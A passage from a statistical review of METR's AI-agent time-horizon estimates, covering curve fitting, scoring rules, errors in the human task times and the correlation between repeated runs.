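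Nguyen and Fithian fit Model 2 by alternating between estimating the difficulties and abilities and refitting $f$, until the estimates converge. They then use the model to calculate marginal horizons. Each estimated difficulty combines the agents' results on the task with the average difficulty of tasks of that length. If every agent fails a task, the results show only that it is very hard, and the estimate relies heavily on $f$. The estimated difficulties of the hardest tasks are therefore a weak check on the shape of $f$.

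### Testing the predictions on unseen families

A more flexible curve always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well as a simpler one, so Nguyen and Fithian tested each version on tasks it had not been fitted to. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each version to four of them, and predicted the runs in the fifth, repeating this until every group had served as the test. Splitting by family keeps similar tasks from being in both the training and the test data. All 26 agents appear in every training set, so the test measures how well each version predicts known agents on unfamiliar tasks, but not how well it would predict a new agent.

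The predictions were judged with proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a predicted probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability. Absolute error is not proper because it rewards exaggerated predictions. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, predicting 70% gives an expected error of 0.42, while predicting 100% gives only 0.30. The Brier score, which squares the error, is proper. In the same example, its expected penalty is 0.21 for predicting 70% and 0.30 for predicting 100%.

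The log score is also proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an agent fails a task, the log penalty is 4.6 for a prediction of 99% success and 0.92 for a prediction of 60%. The corresponding Brier penalties are 0.98 and 0.36.

Both scores evaluate the whole success curve. To evaluate a horizon directly, Nguyen and Fithian used an elementary score, which penalizes errors on either side of it. For the $q$ horizon, the penalty is $q$ for a failure on a shorter task and $1-q$ for a success on a longer one. For the 80% horizon, these penalties are 0.8 and 0.2.

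With these penalties, the expected total is lowest when the horizon includes the task lengths at which the agent succeeds more than $q$ of the time and excludes the rest. For a task at which the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the expected penalty is $q(1-p)$ if the horizon is longer than the task and $(1-q)p$ if it is shorter. The longer horizon therefore has the lower expected penalty exactly when $p > q$. Because the score at a single $q$ is noisy, Nguyen and Fithian averaged it over values of $q$ from 45% to 55% and from 75% to 85%.

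Nguyen and Fithian used four measures: the log score, the Brier score and the two averaged elementary scores. They calculated each with equal-task, equal-family and square-root-family weights, which gives 12 combinations.

Models 1 and 2 both had better point estimates than the baseline on all 12 measures. This is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because the measures all judge the same predictions. The Brier score is even exactly twice an average of elementary scores. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the elementary score at every success level, and the baseline was worse at almost every level above 40%.

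Although the point estimates are better, most of the 95% intervals for the difference included zero when Nguyen and Fithian compared Model 2 with the baseline one agent at a time. The evidence gets stronger only when they pool the agents, and much of the gain comes from six agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For those six, the new versions change the 50% horizon substantially, in some cases to a value outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest agents, the three success curves are nearly the same.

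Most of the improvement seems to come from replacing the straight line with a curve, since that is the only difference between Model 1 and the baseline, and Model 1 already does better on every measure. Nguyen and Fithian also carried out the three steps of anchoring separately, with a plain Rasch model followed by a spline, and the predictions were nearly as good as those of Models 1 and 2. The advantage of Model 2 is that it can estimate how much tasks of equal length differ, which the other two versions cannot.

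### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In Nguyen and Fithian's fit, difficulty rises roughly linearly with log human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. An agent that can do half of 3-minute tasks can therefore do almost half of 30-minute tasks. The six agents' raw success rates show the same plateau, but the baseline does not flatten there.

A tenfold gain in horizon therefore means much less in this range than above it. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that average difficulty rises by 0.5 units between 3 and 30 minutes and by 3.3 units between 30 minutes and 5 hours, that the common slope is 0.6, and that tasks of equal length do not differ. The gains in success are then as follows:

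| Gain in 50% horizon | Success at the shorter length | Success at the longer length |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 30 minutes | 50% to 57% | 43% to 50% |
| From 30 minutes to 5 hours | 50% to 88% | 12% to 50% |

Both gains look the same on METR's logarithmic chart, but the second row is the only one in which the better agent does much that the weaker one could not.

Horizons in the flat stretch are also sensitive to small errors in estimated ability. In the example, 0.5 units of ability cover 3.3 doublings of time, so an error of 0.15 in an agent's ability doubles or halves its horizon. Above 30 minutes, the same change requires an error of a whole unit. This is why the six agents' horizons change so much from one version to another while their predicted success rates change only moderately.

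Nguyen and Fithian suggest showing success rates at fixed task lengths alongside the horizons. Their chart plots each agent's chance of success at seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the agent's release date. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes run close together, which shows that progress from one horizon to the other was small.

The cause of the flat stretch is uncertain. Lewis attributes a different kink in METR's results to the suite's mix of two kinds of task. The current suite has 66 single-step SWAA tasks and 157 HCAST tasks, most of which need many steps. A chain of steps magnifies small differences between agents. Over 50 steps, a 99% success rate per step gives 61% overall, and a 98% rate gives 36%. But the two kinds meet at tasks that take humans about one minute, below the flat stretch. The change in task type could still partly explain the flat stretch if even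 the shortest HCAST tasks require skills that the SWAA tasks do not, such as running commands and reading their output.

Moss's earlier model used a straight line for $f$. Moss judged from a plot of the residuals that there was not too much curvature, apart from a cluster of very short tasks that were unexpectedly easy. This disagrees with Nguyen and Fithian less than it seems to, because a line can fit well across the whole suite and still be wrong over four doublings in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian's evidence about that range is better, because they compared a bent curve with a straight line on tasks not used to fit either one.

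Most leading agents' horizons passed 30 minutes some time ago, so the flat stretch affects estimates of past progress more than estimates of current horizons. A similar stretch could occur among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why tasks longer than the present maximum of 30 hours should follow the same line, and an analyst who fits only a straight line would not notice if they didn't.

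### What METR's number measures

The abilities from Model 2 don't depend on $f^{-1}$. Nguyen and Fithian scaled and shifted them to fit the logarithms of METR's published horizons, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. If log horizons have a standard deviation of 2.5 doublings, the typical discrepancy is only 0.16 doublings, or about 12%. Model 2's own horizons, which do depend on $f^{-1}$, are visibly further from METR's.

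The arithmetic of the Rasch model helps explain this. Write $y_{ij}$ for the result of one run at each task, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With the difficulties and the slope given, the log-likelihood of agent $j$'s results is

$$b\,\theta_j\sum_i y_{ij} \;-\; b\sum_i y_{ij}d_i \;-\; \sum_i \ln\!\left(1+e^{b(\theta_j-d_i)}\right).$$

The middle term does not contain $\theta_j$, so the results affect the estimated ability only through the total number of passes. Two agents that each pass 120 tasks get the same ability, even if they passed different ones. This holds for any difficulties, including when $d_i$ is the logarithm of human time and $\theta_j$ is the logarithm of the horizon. METR's weights, its separate slopes and the extra terms in Model 2 make the relation inexact, but METR's horizons and the Rasch abilities are both close to the overall score on another scale.

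Lewis reached the same conclusion from the published numbers. An agent's log horizon is nearly linear in its raw score on the suite, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of score. One would expect this from the suite's range of task lengths, which run from about one second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them.

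METR's figure thus behaves like a measure of general ability on the suite, converted to minutes with a straight line. For an agent in the flat stretch, it isn't a good estimate of the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian would rather not call such a figure a time horizon, though they consider it a useful measure of ability. Above 30 minutes, where the conversion is close to a straight line, the figure can serve as both a measure of ability and a time horizon.

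The choice between minutes and ability also changes how large an advance appears. According to Lewis, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice that of Opus 4.5. Measured in minutes, that one release was a bigger step than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, a conclusion Lewis finds absurd. On the ability scale, it was a little over one doubling. A unit of ability in the Rasch model has a fixed meaning, since it multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. But these are the odds of passing tasks in the suite, and Lewis objects that equal steps on that scale need not be equal steps in anything broader.

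### BRIDGE and benchmarks without human times

METR's method requires a human completion time for every task, and paying people to attempt long tasks is slow and expensive. In its 2025 study of other domains, METR used a rougher method for benchmarks that publish only an overall score. It assumed the usual slope of about 0.6 and, using estimates of the tasks' lengths, searched for the horizon that would produce that score. METR warned that the errors can be large when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length.

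Liu and colleagues tried to do without human times on new benchmarks altogether. They pooled results from METR's original 170 tasks with four other benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software issues.
- MLE-bench has machine learning competitions, of which they used 38.
- GDPval has professional work from 44 occupations.
- Cybench has security challenges in which the agent must find a hidden string.

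They then fitted the two-parameter model to all the results together, after reducing each agent's repeated runs on a METR task to a single pass or fail result.

The line fitted between difficulty and log human time on the METR tasks had an $R^2$ of 0.81, with human time increasing by a factor of 2.26 per unit of difficulty. The line can be used to convert any task's difficulty, or any agent's ability, into a time.

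An $R^2$ of 0.81 is high, but the suite covers a very wide range of task lengths. If the log times have a standard deviation of 4 doublings, the typical error of the line is still 1.7 doublings, a factor of more than three. This is consistent with the wide spread Moss found. A flat stretch in the middle would not lower $R^2$ much, so the result does not contradict Nguyen and Fithian's.

Liu and colleagues regress time on difficulty, which is right for predicting how long a task of known difficulty takes people. Estimating an agent's horizon requires regressing difficulty on time, because the horizon is the time at which average difficulty equals the agent's ability. When the relation is imperfect, the two regressions give different lines, whose slopes differ by a factor of $1/R^2$. With difficulty regressed on time, each additional unit of difficulty would multiply human time by about 2.74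 instead of 2.26. This would make the horizon 2.6 times longer for an agent five units above the average difficulty of METR's tasks, but would change it little for an agent near that average.

It is also unclear how firmly the data link the benchmarks. Only about half of the possible agent-task pairs had results. When Liu and colleagues deleted half of those results at random and refitted the model, the new difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the originals. But the real gaps are not random. Their list includes 14 agents with results on METR's tasks, the most recent being Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only six of the 14 also had results on SWE-bench Verified, and none had results on MLE-bench or GDPval. Those two benchmarks are therefore connected to human time only indirectly, through agents that had also attempted other benchmarks.

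### Does the relation have to be a straight line?

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the linear relationship. They argue that if capability grows exponentially over time, the log-odds of success grow linearly, and therefore so do the estimated abilities. Difficulty is on the same scale as ability, so it must be linear in the logarithm of human time.

The conclusion mentions human time, but the premise does not. To complete the argument, one has to assume in addition that horizons grow exponentially. With $T$ for the release date, the two assumptions are

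$$\theta = A + kT \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2 h = B + gT.$$

Eliminating $T$ gives

$$\theta = A + \frac{k}{g}\,(\log_2 h - B).$$

Ability is then a linear function of log horizon. An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability, so difficulty is a linear function of log human time.

The algebra is correct, but the evidence for the second assumption is METR's trend, and METR calculates its horizons by assuming that difficulty is linear in log time. The argument therefore assumes much of its conclusion. Without that assumption, steady growth in ability is compatible with any rising curve that converts human time to difficulty. If the curve had a flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, horizons would grow quickly through that range and then slow down.

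Liu and colleagues don't need the argument, since they have a scatter plot of task difficulty against human time. But the argument weakens their claim to have confirmed METR's exponential trend independently. Without human times, they found that abilities rise roughly in a straight line with release date. The growth becomes exponential in hours only when they convert abilities to hours with a line fitted to METR's tasks.

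### Checking the predicted times

Annotators sorted the issues in SWE-bench Verified into four groups by expected working time: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Liu and colleagues compared their predictions with these groups. The median predicted time rose from each group to the next, and the predictions matched the groups better than three alternatives did. A simple conversion of each task's success rate into a time gave times that were too short. The estimates Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions were bunched together and did not separate the longer groups.

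Cybench records the actual time the first human solver took on each task. Of the predictions, 92.3% were within a factor of two of the recorded time, but the $R^2$ was only 0.45. These figures suggest that the tasks did not differ much in length. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, predicting the same average time for every task would have put about 80% within a factor of two. Liu and colleagues also excluded every task that no agent solved, which removed the hardest ones. The first solver in a competition is likely to be faster than the people METR timed, so a correct calibration should not match Cybench's times quite this closely.

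The other two benchmarks provide little evidence. For each MLE-bench competition, Liu and colleagues treated a valid submission, an above-median result and a medal as three separate tasks, and the medals had the longest predicted times, mostly 4 to 64 hours. But nobody can win a medal without a valid submission, so medals were bound to appear harder. On GDPval, the most common predicted times were 4 to 15 minutes, which seems short for tasks that experienced professionals designed to reflect their real work. Gemini 3 Pro decided which answers passed, without seeing an expert's answer. If it was too lenient, the tasks would look easier, and therefore shorter, than they are.

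A larger study found a much weaker relation. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) estimated difficulties with a Rasch model on 17 benchmarks, including METR's tasks, and predicted human time for the 1,676 tasks that had one recorded. The rank correlation between predicted and recorded times was 0.42 on unseen tasks. On benchmarks left out of the fit, it averaged 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across benchmarks. By comparison, an $R^2$ of 0.81 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.9. Rank and ordinary correlations are not identical, and noise accounts for some of the gap because the study had only 1.2 runs per agent-task pair.

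Another reason is that estimated difficulty reflects everything that makes agents fail. Krsteski and Meyer list whether a task is feasible, how strict the scoring is, and whether agents have seen the task before. The description of one SWE-bench Verified issue, from the web framework Django, leaves out necessary information. Agents solved it only 9% of the time, which places its difficulty above the 90th percentile for the benchmark. The *BRIDGE* line would convert that difficulty into a long human time, although someone who knows what is wanted may be able to change the code quickly. An analyst who wants horizons on a new benchmark would be safer timing people on a sample of its tasks than borrowing the line from METR's suite.

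## Allowing for errors in the human times

Timing people doesn't give exact task lengths either. A task that METR lists at one hour might take most skilled people two hours, if the one person who finished it happened to know the tools. Agents will then fail it more often than other one-hour tasks, so part of the residual spread comes from errors in the human times.

A marginal horizon should account for real differences in difficulty but not for METR's timing errors, which change only the length listed in METR's table and not the user's task. Treating the whole spread as real makes the 80% horizon too short. The exception is for users who can only guess how long their own tasks would take a person, because the chance of success at a task they believe takes an hour also depends on their own errors.

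### How large the errors are

In the March 2026 note for METR, Barry estimated the errors in the human times. A task's true length is the time a skilled person would typically need, which one could learn only by timing a great many people. Barry assumed that the time for a successful attempt is the true length multiplied by a random factor, which follows a log-normal distribution with the same spread for every task. Barry estimated this spread from tasks that several people completed, and found that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true length. For the experts' estimates, Barry used tasks that people completed after an expert had estimated them, and found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4.

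Barry's settings give these errors in doublings:

| Source of the human time | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 1.1 doublings |
| Geometric mean of two | 0.8 doublings |
| Geometric mean of four | 0.6 doublings |
| Expert's estimate | 1.5 doublings |

Averaging helps, but in the comments on *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Kwa wrote that tasks often have two timed attempts or fewer. The figure for estimates may also be too favourable, because it comes from tasks that somebody later finished, while the tasks that still have only an estimate include some that everyone failed. When METR (2026) revised the suite in January, it gave 13 tasks a new human time without changing the tasks.

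These errors are too small to explain most of Moss's residual spread of 2.2 doublings. The variances of independent errors add, so removing an error of 0.8 doublings leaves $\sqrt{2.2^2-0.8^2} \approx 2.05$. Removing the error of 1.5 doublings in an expert's estimate leaves about 1.6. This calculation is rough because Moss estimated a single spread for both kinds of task.

The log-normal distribution may not be the right one for the human times. Korenblit, a data science student, added errors in these times to Moss's model and found that a distribution with heavier tails fitted the timed attempts much better. Most attempts at a task take similar times, but a few take far longer. When a task has only two successful attempts, one very slow person can raise its listed length a lot. Korenblit also raised the standard deviation of the error in the experts' estimates from 0.8 to 1.25 in natural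 logarithms, and the results changed little.

### How noise flattens the curve

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1 when all task lengths are correct. Suppose also that tasks of every length are equally common, and that the table lists half of them at four times their true length and the other half at a quarter of their true length.

| Listed length | True lengths | Success at the true lengths | Average | Success if the listed length were correct |
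|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes or 4 hours | 98% or 50% | 74% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 1 hour or 16 hours | 88% or 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 4 hours or 64 hours | 50% or 2% | 26% | 12% |

The 50% horizon is still four hours, but the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon falls from 92 minutes to 44. Among tasks listed at one hour, the harder ones lower the success rate more than the easier ones raise it, just as with real differences in difficulty. This is why Barry expects noise to lower 80% horizons in general. With errors of the size Barry estimated, the 80% horizon would fall less, to about 82 minutes if every length came from two successful attempts and about 64 minutes if every length were an expert's estimate.

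The 50% horizon doesn't move in this example because the errors balance at each listed length, but they no longer balance near the end of the suite, where long tasks are scarce. Suppose 40 tasks really take four hours and 10 really take 16 hours, and the table lists a fifth of each group at four times the true length and another fifth at a quarter of it. Fourteen tasks are then listed at 16 hours, but eight of them really take four. An agent that passes 60% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks will pass 43% of these fourteen. The agent will seem much better at 16-hour work than it is, and its estimated 50% horizon will be too long.

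The flatter slope adds to the problem because most of the suite's tasks are shorter than a strong agent's horizon, so the fit partly extrapolates from shorter tasks. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, a slope of 1 puts its 50% horizon at 2.6 hours. A slope of 0.73, which errors of 1.5 doublings in the human times would produce, puts it at 3.7 hours.

### Capping the lengths

Barry's simplest remedy was to cap task lengths at eight hours, reasoning that several tasks almost certainly take at least that long. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by 10 to 15%. A reduction of that size would lower METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to between 10 and 11 hours. The 80% horizons and those of older agents changed less.

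Capping the task lengths was bound to shorten horizons somewhat. Barry found it partly reassuring that a few horizons stayed above eight hours, which suggests that wild overestimates of the longest tasks are not the main reason for horizons that long. The raw results also suggest this. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks with listed lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. But a cap can't correct a two-hour task listed at six hours, or any task whose listed length is too short.

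### Adding noise in order to remove it

Barry's other remedy is SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". An analyst adds more errors to the human times, since the existing ones can't be removed, and sees how the horizon changes. If the horizon grows as the errors grow, it would presumably be shorter with no errors at all.

Barry multiplied the human times by random factors whose variance, on a logarithmic scale, was $\lambda$ times that of the existing errors. (The shortest tasks, from SWAA, kept their times because METR had timed them differently and they hardly affect the result.) For each value of $\lambda$, Barry made 200 noisy copies of the data, fitted METR's curve to each one, and then fitted a trend to the resulting horizons:

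$$h(\lambda) = h(0)\,e^{c\lambda}.$$

Here $h(0)$ is the horizon from the original table. The total error variance is $1+\lambda$ times the existing variance, so it is zero at $\lambda=-1$. The corrected horizon is therefore $h(0)\,e^{-c}$.

For Opus 4.6, the results were as follows:

| Tasks | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | 80% horizon before | 80% horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
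| Whole suite | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | about 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Without METR's public tasks | 7 h 11 min | 5 h 20 min | about 51 min | 1 h 1 min |

The correction moves both horizons in the expected directions and brings the estimates from different success curves closer together. A curve with one slope for all agents gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes before the correction and 7 hours 51 minutes after it. The corrected figure is close to the one from METR's curve.

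The size of the correction is very uncertain. A cut from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes implies that doubling the error variance lengthens the horizon by about 57% on average. In Barry's simulations, the 95% range at that level ran from no change to an increase of 150%. The method also assumes that the trend continues at noise levels below that of the real data, where it cannot be checked. Overall, Barry judged that noise might inflate leading agents' 50% horizons enough to justify a cut of about 30%, but that anything from 0 to 60% was possible. For 80% horizons, Barry suggested an increase of about 20%, with a range from 0 to 50%.

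In a January note for METR, Kwa had written that adding random noise to the human times made little difference to the original results. This is compatible with Barry's findings, because the agents of early 2025 were still well within the suite's range, and SIMEX barely changes the 50% horizons of agents older than Claude Opus 4.5.

According to Cotra, METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the corrected figure lies inside it. However, the interval doesn't account for errors in the tasks' listed lengths, because METR's bootstrap draws different sets of tasks but keeps those lengths fixed. If the lengths make the horizon too long, they shift the whole interval upward too.

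### Two kinds of error

SIMEX assumes that the listed lengths scatter around the true ones (classical error). This is reasonable for timed attempts, but with an expert's estimates, the true lengths may instead scatter around the listed ones (Berkson error). For example, an expert who can't tell a group of tasks apart might list them all at 8 hours, which is correct on average, although they really take from 2 to 32 hours.

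With Berkson error, the longest listed task times are not too high on average, so they are no reason to shorten the 50% horizon. SIMEX would still shorten it, because it adds classical noise. Zhao gives a similar warning after applying Barry's settings to another quantity, the number of doublings by which an agent's horizon shrinks if the agent has to succeed in two runs instead of one. On the 1.1 suite, the correction lowered the median for leading agents from 0.52 to 0.43 doublings, which would be too much if the errors were Berkson. The type of error matters a great deal for Opus 4.6, since most of the suite's longest tasks have only estimated times.

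METR's tasks with both an estimate and measured times could help show which kind of error the estimates have. If tasks estimated at eight hours take eight hours on average, the error is Berkson error. If they take less on average, it is at least partly classical. However, people are more likely to finish the shorter tasks in such a group, which would make the estimates look too long.

### The November 2026 reanalysis

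Barry's corrections concern how far noise pushes the horizons in one direction. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post of 29 November, examines how much noise adds to their uncertainty. It allows for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts, and the tasks that nobody completed, rather than treating each human time as exact. These allowances changed the horizons but had little effect on the doubling time.

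Allowing for uncertainty in the human times made the horizons' intervals 14% wider. The increase is modest because independent errors in many tasks partly cancel and the choice of tasks already makes the intervals wide. For Opus 4.5, widening METR's interval of 170 to 729 minutes by 14% on a logarithmic scale would give roughly 153 to 807 minutes.

Errors shared by all the tasks do not cancel. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If everyone METR timed were slower by that factor than the people a user has in mind, every task would be listed at 2.3 times the length it would take those people. Barry's estimate of the spread among single attempts corresponds to a similar factor, about 2.2.

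The factor of 2.3 illustrates the effect of such an error and is not evidence that METR has made one. The correct human time also depends partly on how it is defined. Kwa's January note says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR hired, so an analyst who wants to compare agents with those engineers should use shorter times. Replacing the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean would lengthen the human times by about 25%.

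### Timing only the people who succeed

Kwa and colleagues had 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which only 286 succeeded. METR takes its times from the successes, which tend to come from the faster people. If a task typically takes eight hours, the times of individual attempts vary as much as Barry estimated, and everyone has to stop after eight hours, then half of the people would finish, and the geometric mean of their times would be only 4.3 hours. With the same limit, nearly everyone would finish a one-hour task, so its listed time would be about right. Using only successful attempts therefore underestimates the times of long tasks the most.

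Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for cases such as patients who are still alive when a study ends, can use the failures. If someone stops after eight hours without finishing, the task would have taken that person more than eight hours. An analyst looks for the typical time that makes all the attempts most likely, using

$$L = \prod_{\text{successes}} f(t_k)\;\prod_{\text{failures}} \bigl(1-F(c_k)\bigr),$$

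where $f(t_k)$ is the probability density of finishing in exactly the recorded time $t_k$, and $1-F(c_k)$ is the probability of needing longer than the stopping time $c_k$. If two people finish a task in two and three hours and a third stops after eight, METR lists it at 2.4 hours. With Barry's spread, survival analysis gives 4.2 hours.

According to Kwa's note, METR left the failures out because people often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task. That alone doesn't justify leaving them out, because survival analysis can handle such failures. If someone leaves a two-hour task after 20 minutes because of another appointment, the analysis uses only the fact that the task takes more than 20 minutes, which barely affects the estimate. Survival analysis gives biased estimates when stopping is related to the time still needed, for example if people give up once they see that they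 are stuck. It also doesn't suit someone who submits a wrong answer after an hour and believes the task is done, or someone who lacks the necessary knowledge and would never finish. The person without the knowledge may not count as skilled at the task.

ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. That would raise Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to between 15 and 18. It would raise Barry's corrected figure of 7 hours 38 minutes to about 10 to 11 hours, not far below METR's original estimate. The two corrections may not simply multiply, since both depend heavily on the same long tasks. But making only one of them could leave the estimate further from the truth than making neither.

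The failures can also be used to measure how reliable people are. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits a success curve to the human attempts and defines an agent's horizon as the task length at which the agent's success curve crosses the human one. By this measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizons over the same period. METR gives the human success rates little weight because people had poor incentives to persist with long tasks. If they gave up early, the human curve falls too fast and the agents overtake it too soon. The crossing point is also very sensitive to small errors when the two curves have similar slopes.

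ErnestScribbler could not test one other bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the listed times of those tasks are too short compared with those of the easy tasks, even if everyone succeeded. The horizons of strong agents would then be too short and their growth too slow, and the doubling time would also change. Checking this requires data on who attempted which tasks, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

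## Counting repeated attempts at the same task

Two agents can both have a 50% horizon of one hour, like the pair described earlier for four-hour tasks. Agent A has a 50% chance of solving each one-hour task on any attempt, while Agent B always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. With eight tries per task, Agent A solves 99.6% of the tasks at least once, while Agent B still solves 50%.

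The two agents differ in their run correlation, the correlation between the outcomes of two runs by the same agent on the same task. It depends on what the analyst already knows about the task. If the analyst knows only the task's length, the correlation is 0 for Agent A and 1 for Agent B. An analyst who also knew which tasks Agent B can solve would learn nothing from its runs.

### Why uneven success makes runs correlated

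Draw a task at random from those of a given length. Let $p$ be the agent's probability of success on that task, and let $m$ be the average of $p$ over all tasks of that length. Assume that the agent starts each run afresh, so that its runs are independent once $p$ is fixed. Two runs then both succeed with probability $p^2$ on that task, and with probability $E[p^2]$ on average. If the runs were uncorrelated given the length, that average would be $m^2$, so their covariance is $E[p^2]-m^2$, which is the variance of $p$. A single pass-or-fail outcome has variance $m(1-m)$. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the run correlation, given task length:

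$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{m(1-m)}.$$

For example, if an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of the one-hour tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, the variance of $p$ is 0.16 and the correlation between runs of the same task is $0.16/0.25 = 0.64$. The runs are correlated because a success makes it more likely that the task is one the agent is good at, not because one run affects the next.

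Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use the same identity for language models that answer each mathematics problem many times. They also checked whether attempts are independent once the problem is fixed. One small AI system attempted each of 500 problems 256 times in each of five sessions, and its success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions. After accounting for the problem, the remaining correlation between attempts was about 0.0007. Agents' runs may be less independent. If a task depends on a website that is down on the day of all eight runs, they can all fail for a reason unrelated to the agent.

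An easy way to estimate run correlation from a table of runs is to pick two runs of each task and count how often their results differ. Independent runs would differ with probability $2m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the agent's overall success rate. The run correlation is the proportion by which the observed rate falls below this. For example, if an agent succeeds half the time and its two runs differ on 15% of tasks instead of 50%, its run correlation is 0.7.

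The correlation on METR's tasks seems to be about that high. On about two thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, its runs either all succeeded or all failed. If its average success rate on these tasks is 50% and $p$ follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1), that share implies a correlation of about 0.7 between runs on tasks of similar length.

### Separating difficulty from an agent's fit with a task

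Agent B's runs alone don't show whether the half of the tasks it fails are hard for every agent or just happen not to suit Agent B. To find out, an analyst needs a second agent of similar ability. If only difficulty matters, both agents have the same $p$ on every task, so two runs of a task by different agents have the same outcome as often as two runs by the same agent. If runs by different agents have the same outcome less often, the gap comes from how well each agent suits particular tasks.

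Results from a security benchmark suggest that this gap can be large. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involve finding and repairing vulnerabilities in a software repository. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 67% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra on 64%. Yet Opus solved 33 tasks that Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus never solved. If the two agents had been equally likely to solve any given task, there should have been about 20 such tasks in total, rather than 50.

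One possible reason, specific to this benchmark, is that an attempt counts as a failure if the company's safety filter blocks the request. If the filter reliably blocks a task, that company's agent fails all four attempts, even if the task is easy for other agents.

The two sources of correlation combine in a simple way. Let $\rho_d$ be the run correlation, given task length, that would result from differences in shared difficulty alone. Let $\rho_a$ be the run correlation that remains once the task's difficulty is known as well. Then

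$$\rho = \rho_d + (1-\rho_d)\,\rho_a.$$

Moss's residual spread of 2.2 doublings and the within-task slope of 0.9 calculated earlier give a $\rho_d$ of about 0.39 at the 50% horizon. With a total run correlation of 0.7, $\rho_a$ is about 0.5. This estimate is rough because it combines results for different agents from different analyses. But it suggests that shared difficulty explains only a little over half of the run correlation on METR's tasks, and a plain Rasch model would miss the rest.

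### The beta-binomial model

Model 2 from Nguyen and Fithian accounts for the excess of unanimous run sets mentioned earlier (83% instead of about 60%). It estimates a difficulty for each task and also lets the agent's success probability on that task differ from what its ability and the task's difficulty predict.

Write $\tilde p$ for the predicted probability. The real probability $p$ comes from a beta distribution with mean $\tilde p$:

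$$p \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(\tilde p\,\varphi,\;(1-\tilde p)\,\varphi\bigr), \qquad \varphi = \frac{1-\rho_a}{\rho_a}.$$

The runs are still independent given $p$. The number of successes in a set of runs follows a beta-binomial distribution, which produces more all-pass and all-fail sets than a binomial with the same mean. The variance of this beta distribution is $\rho_a\,\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$, so by the identity above, $\rho_a$ equals the correlation between runs of the same task, given its difficulty.

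The effect is easiest to see in what one run implies about the next. After $y$ successes in $n$ runs, the chance that the next run succeeds is

$$\frac{\tilde p\,\varphi + y}{\varphi + n}.$$

When the correlation between runs is 0.5, $\varphi$ is 1. A predicted 50% chance of success then rises to 75% after one success and to 94% after eight in a row. If the runs were independent, it would stay at 50%.

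Nguyen and Fithian do not report their estimate of the correlation. They also assume that the correlation is the same for every agent, which may be too simple. None of the 12 measures they used to compare their statistical models tests this part of Model 2, because all 12 depend only on the predicted success rates or horizons. Testing it would require comparing the predicted and actual numbers of unanimous sets on tasks left out of the fit.

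In the March 2026 note for METR, Barry also tried a beta-binomial model with the variance of $p$ fixed at $0.1\,m(1-m)$. By the identity, this is a run correlation of 0.1, given task length. That is far too low for GPT-5, because it implies that at a 50% success rate, eight runs would all have the same outcome on fewer than 5% of tasks. Barry was exploring a range of curves and spent little time on each, so this variant is weak evidence of how a realistic correlation would change the horizons.

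### What eight runs are worth

The average of $n$ independent outcomes has variance $m(1-m)/n$. With correlated runs, the covariances between all the pairs add to this, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

This is the variance one would get from a smaller number of independent runs, the effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

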